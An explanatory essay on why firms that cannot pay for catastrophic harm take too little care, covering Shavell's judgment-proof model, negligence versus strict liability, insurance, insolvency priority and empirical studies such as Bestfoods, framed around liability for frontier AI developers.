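# Why companies may be unable to pay for catastrophic harm, and what this means for liability as a remedy for existential risk

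## What does it mean for a company to be unable to pay for the harm it causes?

When a company's product or factory injures people, they can usually sue the company for compensation. Tort law governs these claims, and the resulting duty to pay is called tort liability. It applies to careless drivers and polluting refineries, and some legal scholars now see it as a way to make developers of advanced artificial intelligence careful. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, starts from the worry that someone could use an AI system to spread a dangerous virus or disable a power grid, and that no single developer could pay for the harm. Economists who study law had encountered this problem in other industries decades earlier. The threat of having to pay encourages care only up to the amount the defendant has.

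### What liability is for

The US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes harm, of a kind the courts recognise, to people or property. A person who sues and wins usually receives compensatory damages to cover the loss. For example, a defendant who carelessly causes $3,000 of damage to a building may owe its owner $3,000. In exceptional cases, a court also awards punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct.

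Whether the defendant owes anything depends on which of two rules applies. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so the person suing must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, describes negligence as the dominant rule and says in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. American sellers of defective products also face strict liability.

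Liability compensates people for their injuries and deters others from causing more. (The Congressional Research Service counts punishment as a third purpose.) Compensation may be a weak justification for liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. thought compensation could not be the point of the system, because lawsuits take time and money and compensate only people whose injurer was a wrongdoer and can afford to pay. Shavell cites estimates that support Holmes on cost, with legal and administrative expenses of a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If the only aim were to look after injured people, insuring everyone against injury would probably be cheaper. Economists therefore tend to justify liability by deterrence, though some philosophers of law put more weight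 on the idea that people should answer for the damage they do.

Liability deters a company by turning other people's losses into the company's own costs. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would cost its neighbours $10 million. The expected harm, or average loss, is $10,000 a year. If the neighbours have to bear that loss themselves, the company has no financial reason to reduce the risk. If the company must pay after any explosion, the $10,000 becomes its own expected cost, and economists say it has "internalised" the harm. A valve that halves the risk would then save the company an average of $5,000 a year, so it will buy the valve if it costs less than that. This leads the company to take what economists call efficient care, the level of precaution that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, counting the neighbours' losses as well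 as the company's.

The company also has to decide whether to run the plant at all and how much to produce, which economists call its activity level. The two liability rules affect this decision differently. Shavell shows that in a competitive market, a strictly liable firm's price covers production, precautions and expected harm, so customers who value the product at less than that price stop buying it. A firm under the negligence rule that has installed the valve owes nothing for the explosions that still happen. The neighbours bear the remaining $5,000 a year. Because the firm's price doesn't include that amount, it sells more than it would if it bore the whole cost.

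All of this arithmetic takes for granted that the company would have the $10 million.

### Where the money stops

Most companies have limited liability, which means their owners can lose what they invested but need not pay the company's debts. Under the Delaware Code's *Liability to 3rd parties* (2012), the debts of one common type of American company, "whether arising in contract, tort or otherwise", belong to the company alone, and no one owes them merely because they own or manage it. Shareholders in an ordinary corporation have much the same protection. Some scholars would remove this protection for debts that arise from torts, but it is still the normal rule.

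Suppose a company has $50 million in assets, no debts and no insurance. Its plant explodes and causes $500 million of harm, and a court holds it liable for the full amount. The company can pay only $50 million. Its shares become worthless, but nobody can take the shareholders' houses or savings to cover the other $450 million, so the victims bear that loss.

Ten cents on the dollar is close to the best victims could hope for, because few companies are free of debt. When a company cannot pay everyone it owes, insolvency law decides the order in which they are paid. *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026) compares these rankings across countries. Most systems give priority to secured creditors, which are lenders such as banks that have a claim over particular assets, such as a building, if the borrower defaults. Most treat accident victims as ordinary unsecured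 creditors, who share whatever is left in proportion to what each is owed. In a liquidation, shareholders get nothing until every creditor has been paid in full.

If the company in the example has a $30 million bank loan secured on its plant, the bank takes $30 million of the $50 million. *Claim Priorities in Bankruptcy and Favorable Claim Types* explains that American law also puts some other claims ahead of ordinary unsecured ones, including the costs of the bankruptcy and some unpaid wages. If those come to $5 million, $15 million is left for the victims, or three cents for every dollar of harm. They would get less if the company also owed money to suppliers, who would share in that $15 million.

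The ranking of creditors varies across countries and areas of law. France, India and Brazil put employees' wage claims ahead of secured lenders, and Spain gives tort victims some priority. American law gives priority to claims by people injured by drunk drivers, but ordinarily not to claims by the neighbours of a factory that explodes. *A Sea Change in Creditor Priorities* points out that maritime law has long put involuntary creditors, such as accident victims, ahead of secured ones.

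The usual order is contentious because accident victims, unlike banks, do not choose to take on the risk. A bank can ask for more collateral or a higher interest rate if the borrower looks risky. Tort victims cannot negotiate terms in advance, so Casey and Gurrea-Martinez class them among the "non-adjusting" creditors. They describe the argument of American law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried that full priority for secured lenders, combined with limited liability, lets a firm keep the gains from a risky activity and pass part of the losses to people who never agreed to bear them. Defenders of the priority reply that it makes credit cheaper and more widely available, which helps firms stay solvent. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would keep secured lenders first by default but allow exceptions where victims have no other protection, such as compulsory insurance. They acknowledge that whether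 the benefits of such exceptions outweigh the costs is an empirical question they have not settled.

A company's market value can overstate what it could pay victims after a disaster. Market value is roughly what investors will pay for a claim on the company's future profits, and a disaster that creates an enormous liability may well destroy those profits too. Customers may leave, a regulator may close the plant, and the best engineers may find other jobs. A firm that investors valued at $1 billion the week before an explosion might have $50 million in sellable assets afterwards. The loss is not always this severe, since a court can sometimes keep the business running so that its later earnings go to creditors, and a company with several healthy divisions can sell one of them. But lawsuits over large disasters can take years, and victims collect from what the company is worth at the end.

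### What "judgment-proof" means

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay judgment-proof. Some use the word only for a defendant with no assets, so that suing them is pointless. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) uses it more broadly, for anyone who cannot pay in full the damages they are liable for, and most later writing, including Friedman's, does the same. On this definition, the company with $50 million and a $500 million judgment against it is judgment-proof, even though it can pay a tenth of the damages.

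Under the broad definition, whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm as well as on the company's assets, so a company that can pay the damages in every ordinary lawsuit can still be judgment-proof against one rare accident. Shavell writes that spoiled food that reaches a mass market or drugs with bad side effects could exhaust the assets of even a large enterprise, and also gives oil spills and the release of radioactive substances as examples. A company that owns $50 million and runs a plant capable of doing $500 million of harm is judgment-proof before any accident happens, which matters because that is when it decides how much to spend on safety.

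Being unable to pay is also different from not being liable. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took the required care owes its victims nothing. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely economic losses, such as the revenue a shop loses when somebody else's accident closes the street. In both situations, people go uncompensated however much money the defendant has. The judgment-proof problem arises only if a court has found, or would find, that the company owes the money.

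Liability insurance can cover part of the shortfall. In return for a premium, an insurer agrees to pay damages that the policyholder owes, usually up to a fixed limit. A company is therefore judgment-proof only against harm that exceeds its assets and insurance cover combined.

When a company cannot pay for the harm it causes, victims bear losses that someone else is legally required to bear. A company that would be unable to pay also has too little reason to prevent the harm, and this can be true even if no accident ever follows. Friedman calls these two failures undercompensation and underdeterrence. Shavell illustrates underdeterrence with an injurer who has assets of $30,000. For that injurer, an accident that creates $100,000 of liability is no worse than one that creates $30,000, since either takes everything.

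When a company can't pay for the harm it causes, victims may go uncompensated and the company may have too little reason to be careful. A remedy for one of these problems can leave the other untouched. If the company's plant explodes and its neighbours have good insurance of their own, or the state runs a fund for them, they receive their money, but the company is no more careful than before. Imprisoning reckless managers might make the company more careful, but it would not compensate the victims. Requiring the company to hold a minimum amount of insurance or assets can help with both problems, although how well it does so depends on details such as whether the insurer can see what precautions the company takes.

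### Three sizes of harm

How badly liability fails depends on how large the harm is, and it helps to separate three cases.

The first kind is harm that the company can pay for, such as an explosion that causes $10 million of harm at a company with $50 million of free assets. Victims may still have trouble proving their case, and lawyers will take a share of what they recover. If the liability rule is a good one, the company has roughly the right incentive to be careful.

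Other harm exceeds what the company can pay but leaves the courts working. The $500 million explosion is one example, and so are far larger events. As yardsticks for a possible AI catastrophe, Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Even a company that could pay $160 billion would cover only one per cent of the pandemic's cost. Yet in both disasters, survivors could bring claims and courts, with interruptions, could hear them. When harm is of this size, victims can recover something, and the company has something to lose. The law may also be able to collect the rest from someone else, such as an insurer, a parent company or a government.

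The last kind of harm leaves nobody to sue or be sued. Human extinction is the clearest example. Philosophers call it a form of existential catastrophe, a term that also includes equally permanent losses of humanity's prospects. A collapse that people survived would belong here too if it left no working courts, or no company, bank or state from which to collect. Even a developer with unlimited funds and insurance would never pay damages for extinction, because no claimant would exist to receive them. The people who run the company would have a strong personal reason to avoid extinction, since they would die too, but they would have that reason even without liability law.

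Whether a loss exceeds a company's means depends on the company, since $500 million could ruin one firm and only reduce another's profits for a quarter. The event itself almost entirely determines whether anyone is left to sue. In practice, it can be hard to separate harm that exceeds a company's means from harm that leaves no one to sue, because a disaster might wreck the courts in one country and spare those in another, with the victims in one country and the company's assets in the other.

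## How does a limit on what a firm can pay change how careful it is?

A company that can pay for only part of the harm it might cause still has something to lose, so it will usually take some care. J. S. Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (University of Pennsylvania Law Review, 1983) and a more general model that Shavell published three years later show how to work out how much. Summers assumed that injurers consider only average outcomes and that nobody sells liability insurance, and Shavell dropped both assumptions.

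### The model

A firm chooses an amount x to spend on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm L, which is greater than the firm's assets, y.

The total cost to society is the care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)L. This is lowest where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. In calculus terms, the derivative is zero:

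1 + p′(x)L = 0

Here p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as care increases, and it is negative. The solution, x*, is the efficient level of care.

Under strict liability, the firm must pay for every accident it causes, but it can't pay more than y. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average outcome, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. Its condition is:

1 + p′(x)y = 0

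The only change is that y, the most the firm can pay, replaces L, the loss it causes. The firm now spends on care until the last dollar reduces its own expected payments by a dollar. Because y is smaller than L, it stops spending sooner.

According to Shavell's Proposition 1, a firm under strict liability takes no care if its assets are very low, and above a certain point its care rises with its assets. Under negligence, a firm is liable only if its care falls short of x*. A poor firm ignores this standard and behaves as it would under strict liability, while a richer firm meets it, even if its assets are somewhat below L.

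### A worked example

Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm. Without precautions, it has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in a given year, and every $10 million spent on care divides that chance by e, or about 2.7. With money in millions of dollars, the chance of an accident after spending x on care is p(x) = 0.01·exp(−x/10), and the harm is L = 100,000.

The condition for efficient care becomes 0.001·exp(−x/10) × 100,000 = 1, which gives x = 10·ln(100), or about 46.1. So the firm should spend about $46.1 million a year. The chance of an accident is then 1 in 10,000, and the expected harm is $10 million a year.

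Now suppose the firm has $10 billion. Replacing 100,000 with 10,000 gives x = 10·ln(10), or 23.0. The firm spends half the efficient amount on care, and the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, ten times the efficient risk. Spending another $23 million on care would reduce the firm's own expected payments by only $9 million, from $10 million to $1 million, so the firm is better off not spending it. But that spending would reduce the total expected harm by $90 million, from $100 million to $10 million.

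A firm with $1 billion spends nothing on precautions and leaves the risk of an accident at 1 in 100. The first $1 million of precautions would lower that risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. Because the firm can lose at most $1 billion, this would reduce its expected loss by only about $1 million.

The gap widens much further if the potential harm grows and the firm's assets don't. If L rises to $10 trillion (10 million in the formula's units), efficient care doubles to $92.1 million, which would reduce the chance of an accident to one in a million. The firm with $10 billion still spends $23.0 million, because L doesn't appear in its calculation. Its risk of an accident is now 1,000 times the efficient level, and the expected harm is $10 billion a year.

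In this example, the firm's risk is L/y times the efficient risk whenever it takes any care. This ratio depends on the formula chosen for p(x), but under any formula in which care works this way, raising L above what the firm owns does not make it more careful. The same is true where accidents vary widely in size, because every loss above the firm's assets costs it the same amount.

### Why negligence does better

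Under strict liability, extra care makes a firm less likely to have to pay. Under negligence, a firm that meets the required standard of care owes nothing even if an accident happens. Negligence therefore gives the firm an additional reason to make the last increase in care needed to meet the standard.

To decide whether to comply, the firm compares the cost of meeting the standard, x*, with the lowest cost it could achieve by ignoring it, the minimum of x + p(x)y. In the worked example, a firm that ignores the standard and has more than $1 billion always has expected payments of $10 million. It will therefore comply if doing so requires spending at most $10 million more on care than it would if it ignored the standard. This condition is met once its assets reach L/e, or about 37% of the harm. Ganuza and Gomez (2004), in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, reach the same threshold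 with a mathematically similar example.

For harm of $100 billion, the threshold is about $36.8 billion, and the two rules compare as follows.

| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability | Yearly accident risk under strict liability | Care under negligence | Yearly accident risk under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | 1 in 100 | None | 1 in 100 |
| $10 billion | $23.0 million | 1 in 1,000 | $23.0 million | 1 in 1,000 |
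| $40 billion | $36.9 million | 1 in 4,000 | $46.1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| $100 billion | $46.1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $46.1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

*Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) treats insolvency as a subsidy for careless firms, because victims bear the harm that those firms can't pay for. It treats the negligence rule as a subsidy for careful firms, because victims also bear the harm from accidents that happen despite due care. The subsidy for being careful partly cancels the subsidy for being careless.

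A negligence rule doesn't get the poorest firms to take the required care. A firm with $10 billion would have to spend $46.1 million to meet the standard, but if it ignored the standard, its care and expected payments would total only $33.0 million. If the harm is $10 trillion, a firm needs about $3.7 trillion in assets before it will comply.

Ganuza and Gomez suggest a lower standard of care for firms that can't pay. They would set due care at the efficient level or at the highest level the firm would actually meet, whichever is lower. In the worked example, the firm with $10 billion would meet a standard of $33.0 million. Its risk would then fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,700, so the more lenient standard would make it more careful. But such a rule rewards firms for having fewer assets. Ganuza and Gomez accept that it doesn't work where firms can manipulate what they own, and they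 think it is better suited to individuals in everyday activities such as cycling. It suits companies poorly because they can often move a dangerous business into a subsidiary.

### When courts cannot say what due care is

The advantage of a negligence rule depends on the firm knowing that a certain level of care will free it from liability. To set this level efficiently, a court must know how much each precaution costs and how far it reduces the risk. Decades of accident records may help when the case involves a railway crossing, but a new technology may have no such records, and experts may disagree about which precautions work at all.

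If courts are so unsure about due care that they find the firm with $40 billion negligent after half of all accidents, however careful it was, meeting the standard no longer protects it. The firm now minimises x + ½p(x)y, as if it had only $20 billion and faced strict liability. It spends $30.0 million on care, compared with $46.1 million under a clear standard and $36.9 million under strict liability. So a negligence rule that courts apply at random is worse than strict liability. Real courts are rarely this inaccurate, and the firm has more reason to take extra care if doing so makes a finding of negligence less likely.

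Causation can weaken negligence's advantage over strict liability even if the standard of care is clear. A person suing for negligence must show that the firm's lack of care caused the injury, and some accidents would have happened anyway. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, find that negligence is better than strict liability only under some conditions when courts take this into account. Suppose courts could perfectly identify the accidents that due care would have prevented, and made a careless firm pay only for those. As the firm's care approached the standard, its expected payments would fall gradually to zero instead of dropping suddenly when it met the standard. A firm that couldn't pay in full would then choose the same care as under strict liability.

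### Why negligence leaves too much of the activity

A negligence rule also leads firms to do too much of the risky activity, because a careful firm doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. In the worked example, those accidents cost the neighbours an average of $10 million a year. Suppose a firm with ample assets expects to earn $50 million a year before spending $46.1 million on care. It will go ahead because it expects to keep $3.9 million, even though society loses about $6 million. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the accidents, so it would stay out.

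This is normally a good argument for strict liability, but it is much weaker for firms that can't pay. The firm with $10 billion faces a total cost of only $33.0 million under strict liability, so it will go ahead with any activity that earns more than that, even though the activity costs society $123 million at the level of care the firm chooses. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Because the utility can't lose more than its assets, it may build the plant even if a safer source of power would be better overall.

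### Why these firms buy too little insurance

A firm could make up for its lack of assets by insuring against the full harm, but it usually has little reason to. Suppose the firm with $10 billion could buy insurance against the whole $100 billion from an insurer that observes its precautions and charges a premium equal to the expected harm. The firm would then take efficient care, because its premium would fall by a dollar for every dollar of expected harm it prevented. It would pay $46.1 million a year for care and $10 million for insurance, compared with $33.0 million for care and expected payments without insurance. Insurance would therefore cost it an extra $23 million a year, mostly to protect other people from losses it would never have paid for.

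If Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000, bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the victim would otherwise bear. A risk-neutral firm that couldn't pay in full would never buy such a policy.

Many people and some firms are risk-averse, which means they will pay extra to avoid the chance of a large loss. In Shavell's model, a risk-averse injurer buys no insurance if its assets are below a critical level. Above that level, it insures fully if insurers can observe its care. If they can't, the critical level is higher and the injurer buys only partial cover above it, because full cover would leave it no reason to be careful and insurers would charge a high premium to account for that.

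Under a clear negligence rule, no firm in the model buys liability insurance, because meeting the standard or going uninsured costs less. Uncertainty about what courts will decide can lead some risk-averse firms to buy it. A government could also make insurance compulsory. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), this tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful if insurers can't.

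### Paying for care and damages from the same money

Shavell assumed that taking care doesn't reduce the money available for damages. This is reasonable for a driver watching the road, but a railway that buys crossing gates has less money left for damages. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a firm that pays for care out of its own assets may take too much care as well as too little, and that its care need not rise with its wealth.

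Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple explanation. If an accident bankrupts the firm, victims take whatever it has left. A dollar that the firm has already spent on care is a dollar they can't take, so the spending costs the firm nothing in that case. On average, a dollar of care therefore costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars. The firm's condition becomes:

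−p′(x)(y − x) = 1 − p(x)

The left side is how much an extra dollar spent on care reduces the firm's expected payments, and the right side is what that dollar costs the firm. The firm still has less at stake than the full harm, which makes it less careful, but care also costs it less, which makes it more careful. As the firm's assets rise, its care starts too low, rises above the efficient level, and then drops back to that level once the firm finds it cheaper to remain solvent.

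The size of this effect depends on how likely the accident is. If the chance is 30%, a dollar of care costs the firm 70 cents. If it is 1 in 10,000, the dollar costs 99.99 cents. In the worked example, the largest possible excess is about $1,000 on a care budget of $46 million, and the firm with $10 billion still spends about $23.0 million. For rare catastrophes, the effect is too small to close the gap.

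van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, object to Beard's result for another reason. It works only if the firm leaves spare money where accident victims could take it. Shareholders who expected a possible bankruptcy would pay that money out to themselves as dividends. In that case, a dollar spent on care is a dollar less in dividends, and the discount disappears. They also find that excessive care vanishes if the firm can adjust its precautions continuously, instead of fixing them for a long period. Their argument covers firms funded entirely by shareholders, and they acknowledge that a firm that buys care on credit could behave differently.

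The basic model takes a firm's assets, y, as given, but a firm can partly choose them, for example by paying dividends or selling its safer businesses. In van ’t Veld and colleagues' model of a competitive industry, where large firms have no cost advantage in production or safety, only the smallest firms survive once the law imposes liability, because they can leave more of the harm unpaid and so charge less. The outcome may be different if large firms can prevent accidents more cheaply.

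Researchers also disagree somewhat about which liability rule is better when care costs money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that strict liability then leads to more care than negligence. But in Miceli and Segerson's analysis, a strictly liable firm can take more care than is efficient, while a firm under negligence has no reason to do so. They also find that firms begin to take efficient care at a lower level of assets under negligence.

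### Precautions that make an accident less severe

So far, care has meant precautions that make accidents less likely without changing how bad they are. Other precautions, such as lifeboats, reduce the harm from an accident but don't make it less likely.

Firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause have especially little reason to take precautions that make accidents less severe. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) gives the example of a firm with assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If the firm cuts a precaution and the harm from an accident rises from 120 to 240, the expected harm doubles from 12 to 24. The firm's expected payment stays at 10, because an accident would take all its assets either way. If it instead cut a precaution that made accidents less likely, and the probability doubled to 20%, its expected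 payment would double to 20.

A firm whose precautions affect only the severity of an accident therefore either takes efficient care and stays solvent, or takes no care and accepts that an accident would bankrupt it. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that it will take care only if its assets are at least the cost of the precautions divided by the probability of an accident, plus the harm an accident would still cause.

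A firm may need a lot of money before it has a financial reason to guard against a rare accident. Suppose an accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and an emergency shutdown system costing $1 million a year would reduce the harm from $10 billion to $500 million. The system is worth having, since it prevents $9.5 million of expected harm a year. But a firm with $1 billion won't buy it. Without the system, the firm expects to pay $1 million a year in damages, because it can pay at most $1 billion if the accident happens. With the system, it expects to pay $1.5 million a year, made up of $1 million for the system and $500,000 in damages. Although the firm could pay the reduced damages in full, risking bankruptcy is cheaper. It would need $1.5 billion before the system became worth buying.

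Many firms can take precautions both to prevent an accident and to limit its damage, and insolvency can distort the balance between the two. A shipowner might leave out the lifeboats and spend more than the efficient amount on navigation equipment. Without lifeboats, the owner would lose all its assets in a wreck, so it may try harder to avoid one. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find this pattern among firms with intermediate assets. Poorer firms spend too little on both kinds of precaution. A negligence rule still works better than strict liability here, because a court can include lifeboats in the standard of care.

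### Gambling near insolvency

The model implies that a firm can become less safe as its finances worsen. If the firm in the worked example lost $8 billion of its $10 billion, it would cut its spending on care from $23.0 million to $6.9 million a year. The chance of an accident would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, even though the plant was the same.

Firms near insolvency also have a reason to choose gambles that are bad on average. Economists often call this gambling for resurrection. Suppose a company has $10 million left after its debts and is considering rushing out a new product. The product has an even chance of earning $20 million or causing $60 million of harm, so on average it loses $20 million. But the owners can lose only the $10 million, so they gain $5 million on average. A company with $100 million would have to pay for the harm in full and would turn the product down.

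Cutting safety spending can be the same kind of gamble. Suppose the firm in the worked example has lost nearly everything and must find $23 million this year to repay a loan. It will certainly fail if it keeps paying for precautions. Stopping would raise the chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but would give the firm a 99% chance of surviving the year. Its owners would probably take that chance because they have almost nothing left to lose.

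Managers or lenders may prevent such gambles. Managers may fear for their reputations or refuse to endanger anyone, and a lender that would lose money in a bankruptcy can insist on limits on what the company does. But a bank with first claim on a valuable building may recover its loan whether or not the company's victims are paid, and it then has less reason to check how the company is saving money.

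## Do firms that cannot pay really take more risks?

Shavell's model predicts that firms with less to lose take less care, but comparing rich firms with poor ones is a bad way to test this. A poor firm may also have older equipment and fewer engineers, so it might have more accidents even if it had to pay for all of them. The more convincing studies look at cases where a court or legislature changed how much some firms stood to lose, and compare those firms with others.

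### The Bestfoods decision

In 1980, the US Congress passed the Superfund law after chemicals seeped out of an old industrial landfill at Love Canal in New York State. The law makes the "owners or operators" of a contaminated site pay for the cleanup, even if the site closed long ago. The average cleanup costs $43 million, which may be more than the company that ran the site is worth. If that company is a subsidiary, the government would like to collect the rest from its parent.

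For years, American appeals courts, which each cover a group of states, disagreed about when a parent company could be liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some held a parent liable as an "operator" if it had the power to control its subsidiary, and others if it was closely involved in running the subsidiary. The rest made a parent pay only where they could "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring limited liability because the owner has abused it, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests. A parent now owes cleanup costs only if a court can pierce the veil or if the parent itself operated the polluting facility. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget do not count as operating the facility.

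The decision gave new protection to the parents of about half the plants in the country's toxic emissions register. It changed little for the other half, because their courts already used the narrow test. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this split as a natural experiment. They subtracted the change in emissions at the other plants from the change at the newly protected plants, to remove any trend common to both groups. Their data cover 1994 to 2003 and 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. Many parents had plants in both groups, so the researchers could compare plants with the same owner.

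Ground pollution, the main kind Superfund deals with, rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others. At plants with publicly traded parents, it rose by about 17%. A regional boom is unlikely to explain the increase, because emissions did not rise at independent plants in the same states, which had no parent to protect.

The plants weren't producing more, either. What changed was their effort to prevent pollution. Improvements to the production process, such as better equipment, became 15% to 17% rarer, and the fall was steeper at plants with publicly traded parents. Akey and Appel found that both the extra pollution and the missing improvements came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, the ones most likely to leave a cleanup bill unpaid. (They advise caution here, because the weaker subsidiaries in the two groups of states differed in other ways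 too.)

Subsidiaries also became financially weaker after the decision, possibly because their parents began to leave less money in them. The proportion with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, compared with an average of 4.3%. Investors seem to have recognized the case's value to parents. Around the oral arguments, shares in the parents with the most plants at stake rose by about 1% relative to those of other parents. They didn't move when the ruling came out, perhaps because investors had already guessed the result.

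This is close to an ideal test of the theory, because Bestfoods affected only the costs that the subsidiary couldn't pay. But the main estimate depends heavily on a statistical choice.

Nearly 85% of the records in the data show no ground pollution. Because zero has no logarithm, Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. On the resulting scale, an increase from zero to 100 pounds counts as much as one from 1,000 pounds to about 101,000. The 5% to 9% is a change relative to the average on this scale, so it does not mean that plants released 5% to 9% more pounds.

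Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that this method can even get the direction of an effect wrong. They recommend Poisson regression, which estimates the proportional change in the expected number of pounds and can handle zeros. They reran the simplest of Akey and Appel's regressions on the original data, with the results below. The standard error measures statistical uncertainty, and an estimate smaller in size than about twice its standard error is hard to distinguish from zero.

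| Method | Records used | Estimated effect of Bestfoods | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of pounds plus one, as in the original | 501,259 | 0.047 | 0.014 |
| The same, on the records that Poisson regression can use | 182,454 | 0.118 | 0.046 |
| Logarithm of pounds, without the zeros | 61,510 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| Poisson regression | 182,454 | −0.050 | 0.138 |

The Poisson estimate is negative but very imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter, so it doesn't rule out the original result. Both estimates could be right if more plants began to bury small amounts of waste while the total, which depends mostly on a few heavy polluters, stayed about the same. Cohn and colleagues reran only one version of the analysis, which lacked the controls that compare plants under the same parent company.

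This criticism does not apply to the finding about prevention, because Akey and Appel recorded only whether a plant had made an improvement, which requires no logarithmic scale. That finding is also the closest to Shavell's prediction, which is about how much firms spend on care.

The Apex Oil decision of 2008 moved the law in the opposite direction by making it harder for companies to shed certain cleanup duties in bankruptcy, which left less for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that bond prices fell and loans became more expensive for the exposed firms, and that pollution fell among firms near bankruptcy that released the chemicals in question. Lenders seem to watch a borrower's safety when their own money depends on it.

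### Oil wells and fuel tanks

Governments can also raise what a firm stands to lose by making it buy coverage for harm beyond its assets, as Texas did with its oil and gas producers in 2001. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers set each producer's premium based on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A small company with a bad history could no longer count on bankruptcy to keep down the cost of its risks.

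Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's administrative records to track what happened. Small producers had substantially better environmental outcomes and produced less. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some of it stopped altogether, mainly at high-cost operations that may have done more harm than good.

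Boomhower's results support the theory on two points. Small producers had been running their wells less safely than they would have if they had to pay for the damage, and some had been producing oil and gas that wasn't worth the risk, which is the activity-level problem. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from firms becoming more careful and how much from careless firms shrinking. The distinction may not matter to people living near the wells, but it matters a good deal for predicting what would happen in an industry with only a handful of firms, where no safer competitor may be ready to take over the work.

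Underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations, raise a similar problem. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) conclude that insurance can succeed where fines and rules fail. They argue that fines after a leak don't work well on small owners, who can escape them by declaring bankruptcy, and that small owners may also ignore rules that require them to manage the risk in advance.

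The best evidence for this comes from Michigan. Many American states run funds that pay to clean up leaks from fuel tanks, but Michigan closed its fund and left the job to private insurers. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates that this change reduced leaks by more than 20%, or more than 3,000 over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, the saving is about $400 million, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* Private insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, which gave owners a reason to replace or close them before they leaked.

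This study often appears in discussions of firms that can't pay, but under the old system the state fund protected rich and poor owners alike from the cost of a leak. The study shows that owners become more careful when somebody starts charging them for risk. It is weak evidence of how careless they would have been with neither a fund nor an insurer to cover the cost. It also covers only Michigan, where other things may have changed in the same years.

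### Small firms under strict liability

US states have their own versions of Superfund, and only some impose strict liability. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared accidental releases of toxic chemicals under the different laws. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe overall, but in states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases.

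This pattern is what one would expect if small firms were taking on the dangerous work because they had less to lose. But comparing states is difficult because they don't choose their laws at random. A state may adopt strict liability because it has suffered many spills, and a simple comparison would then make the law look harmful. In a working version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, the benefit of strict liability appears only when the statistical model allows for this, so the overall result depends on correctly modelling why states pass such laws. The finding about small firms has a weakness too, because firm size is only a rough measure of ability to pay when small firms may be well insured and large ones deep in debt.

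### What people do in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can set how much each participant is able to lose, so the results aren't affected by other differences between poor and rich firms. *Relative performance of liability rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2014) compares strict liability, negligence and no liability in an experiment where participants act as firms. Each firm can pay to make an accident less likely, but can't always compensate the third parties an accident harms.

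In an earlier version of the study (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart 2012), strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both led to more safety than no liability, as the theory predicted. But participants who faced no liability spent far more on safety than a purely selfish firm would, so liability added much less than expected.

The participants' spending also didn't depend on how much they could pay. The study's own model predicted this for the situation being tested, so the result isn't clearly evidence against Shavell. For example, suppose a firm can buy only one safety device, and the device costs less than the expected damages it would save even a fairly poor firm. Then both richer and fairly poor firms will buy it, and only firms with very little money would choose differently.

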